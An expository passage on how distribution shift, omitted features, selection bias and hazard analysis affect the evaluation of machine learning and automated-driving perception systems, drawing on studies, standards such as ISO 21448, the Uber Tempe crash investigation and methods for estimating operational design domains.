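The "WhyShift" study, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), applied this decomposition to many pairs of places. It used five data sets from the American census and traffic records. The programs predicted whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved house or has public health insurance, whether a road accident is severe, and whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes. The table lists the pairs the study examined in most detail.

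| Prediction | From | To | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
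| Income | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The team chose these pairs to show a wide range of shifts, and constructed the last one by sampling people by age. For the larger collection, the study reports that conditional shift caused more than half of the drop in 87% of 169 pairs where accuracy fell by over 8 points, but its introduction gives the share as 80%. The study also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs, although at least one of them, the comparison of 2010 with 2017, had a smaller drop. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but conditional shift was clearly the main cause of the drop in most comparisons between places.

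Liu and colleagues suspect that the reason is missing features, such as economic and political conditions that differ between states, but the decomposition can't confirm this. They also expect conditional shift to be less common with images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed for the answer. This applies to a system's own inputs, but a factor model of a pedestrian detector uses a table of metadata even though the detector receives images, so it can have the same gaps as a census table.

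The type of shift also affected how well accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the new data. Across 22 training methods, each with 200 settings, the first explained 84% of the variation in the second when the mix of ages changed, but only 19% between California and Puerto Rico. A buyer who chose the best program in California would have had little assurance that it was among the best in Puerto Rico.

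### Whether an extra feature restores performance

For the move from California to Puerto Rico, the team looked for the people whose predicted incomes differed most between programs fitted to each place. They were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs usually require a lot of communication, so the team guessed that language mattered and added a census column for English proficiency.

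With this column added, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico, but only from 81.7% to 81.8% in California. The drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. An evaluator with data from California alone would have had almost no reason to collect the column, because it barely improved accuracy there.

The same column made no significant difference for the move from California to South Dakota, where the drop was 9.9 points and mostly due to conditional shift, so whatever was missing there was something else. The improvement for Puerto Rico doesn't prove that language barriers cause the difference in incomes. Limited English is much more common there, so the column could partly be a proxy for other differences between the two economies.

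Some omitted features can't be handled in this way. Local prices might help explain why people with the same job are less likely to earn $50,000 in Puerto Rico than in California. But if every Californian record had one price level and every Puerto Rican record another, the data sets would have no feature values in common, so the decomposition would have nothing to compare. A program trained only on Californian records also couldn't learn the effect of prices.

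Collecting cases from the new place is an alternative to identifying the feature. In the same study, adding 250 cases from the most affected group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 randomly chosen cases from there.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the study by Liu and colleagues, extended it to eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Conditional shift was still the most common type, and methods designed to resist distribution shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on hidden confounders, which are omitted features that influence both the recorded features and the outcome. If their frequency differs between places, a relation that holds within every place can reverse when an analyst pools the data. Methods that search for relations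 common to all places may then find the wrong one or discard useful information.

Reddy and colleagues show mathematically and in experiments that proxies for the hidden confounder can improve predictions in new places, even if the proxies don't cause the outcome. This fits the result for English proficiency. The evidence from real data is indirect because nobody has recorded the confounders.

### Estimating the effect of a shift without new labels

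All these comparisons need correct answers from the new place, which may arrive late or be expensive. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, that tries to do without these answers. It first uses optimal transport to match new cases to old ones so that the total difference between their features is as small as possible. It then gives each new case the correct answer of its old match and uses these answers to estimate the system's error. Finally, it switches features between their old and new values and uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in error among the features.

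This works if the shift changes the features but not the correct answers. A dirty lens, for example, changes the picture of a handwritten 4, but the digit is still a 4. If the probabilities of the possible answers differ by at most ε between each old case and its new counterpart, the estimated error is wrong by at most 2ε (for an error measured from 0 to 1).

Decker and colleagues simulated eight kinds of image corruption on four collections of images. They then restored parts of each image and compared the actual recovery in performance with the contributions the method had calculated. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. They were much weaker on tables missing a quarter of the values in one column, where seven of the eight were 0.12 or lower, although the method usually still did better than two simpler ones.

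The assumption fails when an omitted feature changes the correct answer. Suppose that 70% of Californians with a certain job, age and education earn over $50,000, but only 40% of similar people in Puerto Rico do. The method would match the two groups and copy the Californian answers, so it would not explain a drop in accuracy and could assign every feature a contribution of zero. Here ε is 0.3, and the guarantee allows an error of 60 percentage points. An analyst can't calculate ε without correct answers from Puerto Rico.

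### Changes in the world and faults in the data

The opposite assumption, that the population has changed but its features still mean the same thing, can also fail. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The program's records may show less listening because people are listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or the software that joins the user and listening tables may have failed to match some users and filled in zeros. The recorded numbers look the same, but in the second case, those users are no more likely to leave than before.

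Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the program's F1 score without using the new labels. The table gives the average error of the estimates.

| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users became more common | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the users' activity set to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

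Each method worked well on the kind of change it assumes, but on the other kind it did worse than assuming no change. If no column records whether the match succeeded, the failed match is an omitted feature, and reweighting can't correct for it.

Many data systems record such details. The proposed method uses them to reproduce the faults in old data whose correct answers are known. If logs show that 60% of ages are currently missing, it deletes ages from the old records at that rate and fills the gaps the way the live system does. It also reweights the old records to match the current population, using only columns that the fault has not affected. The program's score on these altered records is an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test with one fault removed gives an estimate of how much a repair would help.

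The team tested six types of fault, including missing values, outdated summaries of user activity and changed category codes, on 15 data sets that already contained differences between places or periods. With missing values, the combined method's average error in estimating the subscription program's accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was best in most comparisons, but assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate estimate of the F1 score of a program that predicts loan defaults when values were missing. Estimates of the gain from a repair improved in every comparison when the test also reproduced the current population.

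In a simulated 12-week deployment, the number of affected records was a poor guide to which fault mattered. In week 6, user profiles failed to load for a substantial share of subscribers, but fixing this would have improved performance only a little. Correcting a code for payment types would have improved it the most. In week 12, restoring outdated activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. This deterioration was in the data before the team added any faults, and its cause is unknown. An omitted feature that makes customers with similar records more likely to leave could have this effect, and reweighting by the recorded columns would miss it. The main experiments assumed that somebody had correctly identified every fault. When the team introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified,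 the estimates became less accurate. All the added faults were simulated, in fairly simple data systems, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real incidents.

### When another variable accounts for a gap between groups

Evaluators also compare groups within one data set, such as children and adults. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict. So a gap in performance doesn't by itself show that the system treats similar cases differently.

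One proposed method reweights the whole population to match a group's distribution of another variable, then compares the system's performance on the two. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians who look large in the image and 40% of those who look small, whatever their age. If 20% of adults and 70% of children look small, it misses 16% of adults and 31% of children. Reweighting the whole population so that 70% look small also gives a miss rate of 31%, so apparent size accounts for the whole gap between adults and children.

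The children in this example are still in more danger, and the gap may be fixable. The detector might miss small figures because its training images contained too few of them. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparison can't distinguish a poorly trained model from a task that is inherently harder for one group.

Recorded features can account for a gap only if they have the same relation to the outcome in every group. An omitted feature that is more common in one group breaks this condition. In Californian census data, the recorded features accounted for more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predictions of income than in predictions of public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved the predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that race and ethnicity were proxies for something the other features did not capture.

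### When selection creates a gap

A comparison can also mislead because of how cases entered the data. Suppose the detector misses 10% of children and 10% of adults. The car saves video of 20% of the pedestrians it detects, and whenever the driver brakes hard for someone it missed. Drivers brake hard for 80% of missed children and 40% of missed adults. Out of 100 children, the saved videos will contain 8 misses and 18 detections, a miss rate of 31%. Out of 100 adults, they will contain 4 misses and 18 detections, a miss rate of 18%, which is lower only because drivers brake hard for a smaller share of missed adults.

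Reweighting the videos by distance or lighting wouldn't remove this gap, because the selection depends on the outcome itself. Pfohl and colleagues examine the same problem for programs that predict a person's risk. If selection depends only on the program's inputs, the best predictor for the selected people is also right for everyone else. But if selection depends on both the outcome and the group, a predicted risk of 30% can correspond to different true risks in different groups, even if that prediction was correct for every group in the selected data.

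An evaluator who knows the saving rates can correct the comparison by dividing each count by its rate. For children, 8 / 0.8 gives 10 misses and 18 / 0.2 gives 90 detections. For adults, 4 / 0.4 and 18 / 0.2 also give 10 misses and 90 detections. But the videos don't contain these rates, so the evaluator needs another source for how often drivers brake for pedestrians that the detector missed.

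## Expert lists of conditions and investigations of road incidents

Before anyone has tested a system, there are no errors to compare or search, so evaluators must use general knowledge to decide which conditions to record. An accident may later show that they left one out. Both expert knowledge and accident investigations can identify a condition that appears in none of the test data.

### Hazard analysis with guide words

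Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a structured way for a team to imagine how a process could go wrong. The chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1970s, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). The team combines a part of the system with one of its parameters and a guide word. For example, with "valve", "flow" and "too much", the team asks what happens when a valve lets too much through. The method was meant for chemical plants, and its standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle.

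In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision, which they treat as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, strikes objects and reaches a camera, which sends data to an algorithm. Information can get lost at every step. The team divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. To the seven basic guide words, which include "no", "more" and "less", they added ten about space and time. Several analysts spent a year working through the 884 combinations of parameter and guide word and comparing their results.

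| Location and parameter | Guide word | Interpretation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | A surface looks uniform | The algorithm can't match points between images |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
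| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is too short | Details disappear in the dark image |

Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings. The resulting checklist had 947 entries.

Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, which estimates distances by matching points in the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 entries relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test images alone. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three public data sets.

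| Data set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even KITTI lacked about three-quarters of the relevant hazards, so no regression on its images could have estimated their effects. Many of the hazards missing from all three data sets involved the medium, the sensor or several light sources at once. An evaluator who had only the images could not have counted these gaps. However, the percentages weight all hazards equally and exclude any that aren't on the checklist.

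The experts also outlined the areas of the images where they saw a hazard. The error rate in these areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for whole images, depending on the data set and on which of six stereo algorithms the team used. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference.

The results for KITTI were erratic because its correct distances come from a laser scanner, which, like a camera, has trouble with reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. Correct distances were available for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the hazardous areas, where the evaluators most needed them.

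This experiment supports the hazards on the list but can't show how many are missing. Zendel and colleagues do not consider the list final, and Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, says it has over 1,000 entries. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns that the success of a HAZOP study depends greatly on the analysts' ability, and that the number of combinations can become unmanageable.

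If analysts list hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one analyst finds 100 hazards, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second analyst found 40% of the first one's hazards. If the second analyst also found 40% of all hazards, there are 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total, and 60 of them are on neither list. People with similar training tend to think of the same hazards, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

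### Cause-and-effect trees for sensors

Engineers also need to know how a condition leads to an error. *Towards Serious Perception Sensor Simulation for Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (Linnhoff, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2021) proposed that specialists jointly collect chains of cause and effect for sensors. The resulting collection, PerCollECT, is a tree that mainly covers lidar, radar and cameras. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations Using Continuous Verification* (2025) describes its three categories: effects, design parameters of the sensor, and conditions independent of the sensor. An effect is a deviation from the information originally present in the surroundings, and the other two categories are its possible causes. For example, raindrops can create false points by reflecting part of a laser pulse, and the number of false points also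 depends on the receiver's sensitivity.

Evaluators who build a factor model usually record only the independent conditions, such as rain. If every test car carries the same sensor, the sensor's design parameters never vary in the data. When the manufacturer switches to a different sensor, performance in the rain may change even though no recorded condition has changed. Evaluators can use the tree to spot this omission before the switch.

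PerCollECT contains no quantities, so engineers can't use it to determine how much rain is too much. To select the important chains, two experts rate how often each effect or cause occurs in the operational design domain (ODD) and how strongly it affects the system. Engineers can instead vary an effect and measure the system's response, which replaces part of the experts' judgement with data.

Trees are less suitable for conditions that influence one another. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) argues that traditional fault trees have difficulty with such conditions, and proposes trees based on fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the rain is heavy" can be partly true. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) sorts the factors that affect radar into independent clusters, because real surroundings contain too much detail to analyse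 all at once.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any component breaking down. It attributes them to a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness of the system, and a triggering condition, which activates that weakness. In an example from *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a car approaches a gantry over the road (the triggering condition). The car's classifier mistakes the gantry for a wall (the insufficiency), so it brakes for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it.

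The insufficiency can lie in the specification, for instance if the designers forgot an unusual road sign, or in the system's technical capabilities. Whether a condition is a triggering condition therefore always depends on the system. Sun glare may dazzle a camera without affecting a lidar sensor. Stickers on traffic signs don't affect a car that gets its sign data from a map, but they may after an update that lets it read signs by camera. A list of triggering conditions can therefore become incomplete even if nothing on the road changes.

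The wording of an entry also matters. If a camera misses a pedestrian in a dark jacket at night, Zhu advises engineers to record the jacket and the darkness, not just "a pedestrian". A colleague who read only the shorter entry might repeat the test with someone in light clothes and conclude that the problem had gone away.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A scenario can be unknown because it contains a condition nobody has listed, or because it combines listed conditions in a way nobody has considered.

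*Causal Bayesian Networks for Safety* (2025) reports that, for this kind of analysis, the standard recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions and their causes, and Cause Tree Analysis. Cause trees resemble fault trees, which start from a hazard such as a rear-end collision and work backwards to combinations of causes, such as high speed and weak braking.

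ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. It groups conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Zhu recommends describing triggering conditions in the same vocabulary, so that developers can check which parts of the ODD their tests cover. However, a condition with no term in the vocabulary will probably be missing from both the ODD and the tests.

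### Koopman and Fratrik's list

The US road-safety regulator's short description of an operational design domain (ODD) lists road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik describe what "other" has included in their experience with automated vehicle projects. Their list covers four areas: the ODD, the objects and events to which a vehicle must respond, its manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. Examples include blue stop signs, temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, bouncing drink cans, funeral processions, insects smashed on a sensor and tankers half full of liquid.

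They call the list "almost certainly incomplete". Its purpose is only to stop developers from overlooking factors that somebody else already knows about. A shared list can do this well because each company only has to add the factors that surprised it, but the list can't help with factors that haven't surprised anyone yet.

Koopman and Fratrik also warn that a combination of factors can be dangerous even if developers have dealt with each one individually. A list of 100 factors that are each present or absent contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can test them all. Dismissing the rare combinations is also risky, because in a fleet that makes a million trips a day, a situation that occurs on one trip in a million will occur about once a day.

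### Relations between objects and their surroundings

In *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2024) apply a similar objection to scenario-based testing, in which developers vary the details of typical traffic situations. They argue that such tests vary the size, colour or shape of individual objects but neglect how objects relate to each other and to the scene. For example, a network may recognise people in front of buildings but not in a park.

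Suppose a detector misses 40% of people in dark clothing in front of a dark wall, but only 2% if the clothing, the wall or both are light. A tester who starts with light clothing and a light wall, and darkens only one of them in each test, will never see a miss rate above 2%, so each factor will seem harmless. The boundary edge strength that Bayzidi and colleagues measured for pedestrians is one way to record the relation between clothing and background as a feature.

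To find relations of this kind, Padusinski and colleagues compared disorders of human vision with known failures of neural networks and identified seven general deficits. These include failing to separate an object from its background, failing to pick out one person in a crowd, recognising an object only from certain angles, and mistaking a printed pattern for a real object. They then proposed describing every scene at seven levels.

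| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Domain | City |
| +2 | Scene | City park |
| +1 | Group of objects | Vegetation |
| 0 | Single object | Pedestrian |
| −1 | Visible side | Front |
| −2 | Component | Hand |
| −3 | Surface detail | Lettering |

A diagram links the levels and shows whether the system recognised each object, misclassified it, missed it or reported something that wasn't there. If the system recognises scooters downtown but misclassifies them in parks, the scene may be affecting its performance.

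In one trial, a simulated car repeatedly failed a test of recognising a pedestrian crossing the road, because its network mistook a 30 km/h road marking for a car and the vehicle stopped. An evaluator who recorded only the pedestrian's position and speed might have blamed one of those for the failures. In another trial, a lidar network was trained mainly on streets lined with buildings and trees. On a road through a flat meadow, it labelled the road surface more than five metres away as vegetation.

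These examples show that surroundings can matter, but they come from three scenarios, which the team analysed by hand. The meadow also differs from a street in more than one way, so the example doesn't establish which difference impaired the network's performance. Padusinski and colleagues consider automatic labelling essential for practical use, and acknowledge that the number of factors remains a major challenge.

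### What practitioners find hard to specify

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked how people in industry decide which conditions their data should cover, and about runtime monitors, programs that watch a system during use for signs of trouble. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academic researchers with industry experience. The five participating companies ranged from a local start-up to a global telecommunications firm, and included a carmaker and a company working on automated driving.

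The study identifies 17 obstacles in six groups. Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another had a requirement to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Four said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, which can leave the choice to undocumented habits. Three said the design domain itself was unclear.

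Five interviewees found that the safety standards at their companies gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. Their examples concern ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 requires representative data but gives little practical advice on collecting it, so it only partly addresses their complaint.

Monitors raise similar problems. Five interviewees struggled to define what a monitor should measure and when it should intervene. Four could treat the model only as a black box, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details. Monitors also need computing power, which is scarce in a car. One interviewee said that checking every detection with a second program lowers the share of real objects that the system reports.

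Heyn and colleagues chose the participants for their variety, so the counts don't measure how common each obstacle is in the industry. The counts still show that a longer list of conditions would solve only part of the problem, because an engineer who knows that darkness matters also has to decide how many dark images are enough.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, is dated November 19, 2019, and the board reissued it in June 2020 with a corrected title.

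The crash happened at 9:58 p.m., according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, before she entered the car's lane, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation. Poor light may have made her harder to classify, but the system had detected an object. An analyst with a simple table of crashes might miss this and blame darkness.

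The system first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. Because of these changes, it "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object", according to the passage quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019). It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely, KPBS (2019) reported. It had received data about her for the preceding 4.4 seconds without predicting that she would cross.

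The investigators also found that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Because there was no crosswalk at that spot, the system did not recognise that she was crossing. In the terms of ISO 21448, the designers' omission of this behaviour is an insufficiency of the specification. The car's inputs did include information about crosswalks, so this looks much more like a recorded feature handled badly than a missing one.

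Developers can test which kind of failure occurred by replaying the sensor data from an incident through modified software. If the new software responds correctly, the inputs were sufficient and the old software used them badly. If the same inputs could equally well have come from a harmless situation, the system lacks a feature, as when an ordinary camera can't see a pedestrian on an unlit road.

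Uber's evaluators may still have omitted a feature themselves. If their test records did not distinguish crossings at a crosswalk from crossings elsewhere, a good average result for pedestrians could have hidden poor performance away from crosswalks. The NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment procedures as a contributing factor, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

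A table of road conditions would also have left out the operator supervising the car. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and Tempe police had found that the operator was watching a television show. Other contributing factors included Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's impairment and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. If the system under study includes the operator as well as the car, the operator's attention is a performance factor like distance or lighting.

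Koopman and Fratrik's list includes the alertness of a supervising driver and pedestrians crossing far from an intersection. But their paper cites web pages consulted in November 2018, eight months after the crash, so it is not evidence that a list written before the crash would have included these factors. The list could still help later developers who read it.

### How often a factor matters

A single well-documented case can show that a factor exists. The Tempe crash, for example, showed that crossing outside a crosswalk is relevant to automated driving. To estimate how much a factor raises the risk, however, evaluators also need to know how often the system encountered the same condition without an accident.

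Suppose investigators report on ten crashes, eight of them at night. The reports would read the same whether the fleet does 80% or only 10% of its driving at night. At 80%, the crash rate per kilometre is the same by day and at night, but at 10%, the rate at night is (8 / 0.1) / (2 / 0.9) = 36 times the daytime rate.

The overall danger also depends on how common the condition is. If a car fails at half of all crossings outside a crosswalk, and such crossings make up one in 1,000 of its encounters with pedestrians, they cause failures in 0.05% of all encounters. If they make up one in 20, they cause failures in 2.5%. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can know exactly how often each input occurs for a system as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation that depends on how many triggering conditions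 the test happened to include.

Accident reports are also a selective sample. Investigators examine serious crashes more often than near misses, and most existing crash records describe human drivers' mistakes. Zhu therefore favours records of disengagements, when an automated car hands over control or its safety driver takes it, because they include situations that are easy for people but hard for the system. However, safety drivers differ in how soon they intervene, and analysts still need to compare the records with the distance driven in each condition.

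## Operational design domains estimated from data and checked in use

To turn a list of conditions into an operational design domain (ODD), engineers must decide which combinations of values to permit. They can set those limits by judgement, or estimate them from data and then check during use whether the system stays within them. Either way, the limits can refer only to recorded features.

### The ODD as a projection

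Each possible situation can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for every performance factor. The system performs acceptably in some region of this space. An ODD is defined in a projection of the space that keeps only the dimensions for recorded features, so situations that differ only in omitted features share a single point.

Some of the situations that share a point may be safe and others unsafe, so engineers need a rule for deciding whether to permit it. Take the detector that misses 2% of pedestrians on dry nights and 20% on wet ones, and suppose that the highest acceptable miss rate is 5%. With x for the recorded features, u for the omitted one and r(x, u) for the miss rate, two possible rules are:

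- average rule: permit x if Σ P(u | x) · r(x, u) ≤ 5%, summed over all values of u
- strict rule: permit x if r(x, u) ≤ 5% for every value of u

Both rules permit driving by day. The average rule also permits night driving, because the average miss rate at night was 3.8%, but the strict rule excludes it because of the wet nights.

| Rule | Permitted conditions | Share of test cases | Worst miss rate in permitted conditions |
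|---|---|---|---|
| Average, wetness not recorded | Day and night | 100% | 20% |
| Strict, wetness not recorded | Day | 70% | 2% |
| Either rule, wetness recorded | Day and dry nights | 97% | 2% |

Under the average rule, whether night driving passes depends on the weather as well as on the detector. It passes only while at most one in six night cases is wet, so the rule would exclude it in the wetter city, where half are wet. The strict rule excludes night driving in both cities, including all the dry nights on which the detector works well.

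Nobody can apply the strict rule to every conceivable feature. A fixed network's misses are not random, so some combination of image properties identifies each miss, and under exactly those conditions the miss rate is 100%. Engineers must therefore specify the features for which the limit has to hold, and they can't specify one they haven't thought of.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri use measurements of sensor range to limit the operational design domain. A United Nations regulation allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h and prescribes how far ahead the car must be able to detect things at each speed. They take this distance to be 150 metres at 130 km/h. In a simulated village, a camera had a range of 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night, so they exclude night driving from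 the domain. Adding a lidar sensor raised the range at night to 193.4 metres, which would be enough.

Eichenseer and colleagues' rule excludes all night driving at speeds up to 130 km/h, although a range of 135 metres may be enough for a slower car. The simulated night had no light source, so a street with lamps might have passed. A rainy night might have failed by a wider margin, and they recognise that rain and fog need a similar analysis.

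### Kernels around recorded cases

Christensen and colleagues estimate the whole shape of an ODD from records of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. They treat each record as an anchor point and place a kernel around it, which is a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For anchor i, it is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²), summed over all recorded features k

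where wᵢₖ is the kernel's width along feature k. Where records lie close together, the kernels are wide enough to bridge the typical gap between neighbours. An isolated record gets a much narrower kernel, so a single unusual case admits little around it. The combined affinity of a condition x is

α(x) = 1 − Π [1 − αᵢ(x)], multiplied over all anchors

Suppose a condition lies one kernel width from each of two anchors. Each kernel alone gives it an affinity of 0.61, and together they give 1 − 0.39² = 0.85.

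The ODD consists of all conditions whose affinity reaches a threshold. To set this threshold, engineers hold back some of the records and calculate their affinities. If they hold back 999 records and accept a 10% risk of wrongly excluding a valid condition, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it.

Engineers may also have records of conditions that are definitely outside the ODD. If the affinity at any of these points is above a chosen limit, the method narrows the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until the affinity at all of them is below the limit. This gives no guarantee about unsafe conditions missing from the records.

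The team tested the method on artificial ODDs with known boundaries and compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. They measured overlap with the true region on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For an ODD made of two separate discs, the kernels scored 0.855 and the hull, which includes the gap between the discs, scored 0.488. For a banana-shaped ODD, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. In five dimensions, the kernels with a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86% of the outside points. Calibrating the threshold largely solved this problem. In tests that included the five-dimensional ODD, the calibrated method rejected 93.6% to 99.8% of outside points, and the share of valid conditions it wrongly excluded stayed close to its target.

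Christensen and colleagues tested the method on a real application, a system that warns pilots of collisions. They had about 622,000 recorded states for its vertical component and 386,000 for its horizontal one. With the 10% setting, over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% guarantee covers new conditions that occur with the same frequencies as in the records. Many of the test conditions came from parts of the ODD that were rare in the recorded flights, so the low acceptance rates don't contradict the guarantee.

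In a further test, they defined an off-limits region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most eight seconds from losing horizontal separation. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from this region. The kernels accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once the method had examples from the region.

All these results apply only to the recorded dimensions. If wetness is not recorded, a wet night has the same coordinates as a dry one, so records of dry nights are enough to place it inside the ODD. After the move to the wetter city, the recorded features would have the same distribution as before, so the 10% guarantee would still hold even as the miss rate at night rose from 3.8% to 11%. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD shows where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe.

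A missing dimension could still show up as a contradiction in the data. Suppose engineers mark a dry night as inside the ODD and a wet night as outside. Without a column for wetness, the two records have identical coordinates. The method requires engineers to resolve such conflicts before it builds the ODD. If they delete one of the records, they lose what may be the best evidence that a column is missing.

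### Probabilities for each part of an ODD

A boundary doesn't show how often each permitted condition occurs, which matters whenever the requirement is an average. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%. Another tester, with the numbers reversed, will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so for a random picture of a German cat or dog the accuracy is

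4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results.

Wiesbrock therefore divides the ODD into classes of similar situations and gives each class a probability. A driving ODD has too many classes to enter every probability by hand, so engineers specify how often each value of a feature occurs overall and use simple functions to describe dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination of values. Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach for automatic trains, with models of the track, signals, weather and road crossings.

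The probabilities allow testers to draw a representative sample and to decide in advance how large it must be. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d, they need about

n = (z / d)² · p

test cases, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the detector at night, with p = 3.8% and a margin of one percentage point, this is about 1,460 cases. If such a test measures 3.8%, the detector meets the 5% limit with the required margin, despite its poor results on wet nights.

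Wiesbrock describes a similar problem with a requirement that a train system miss at most one person in 100 million. If the system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million, and both groups are equally common, the average is close to the limit. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, using the mix of other conditions within that group, which is the strict rule for one named feature.

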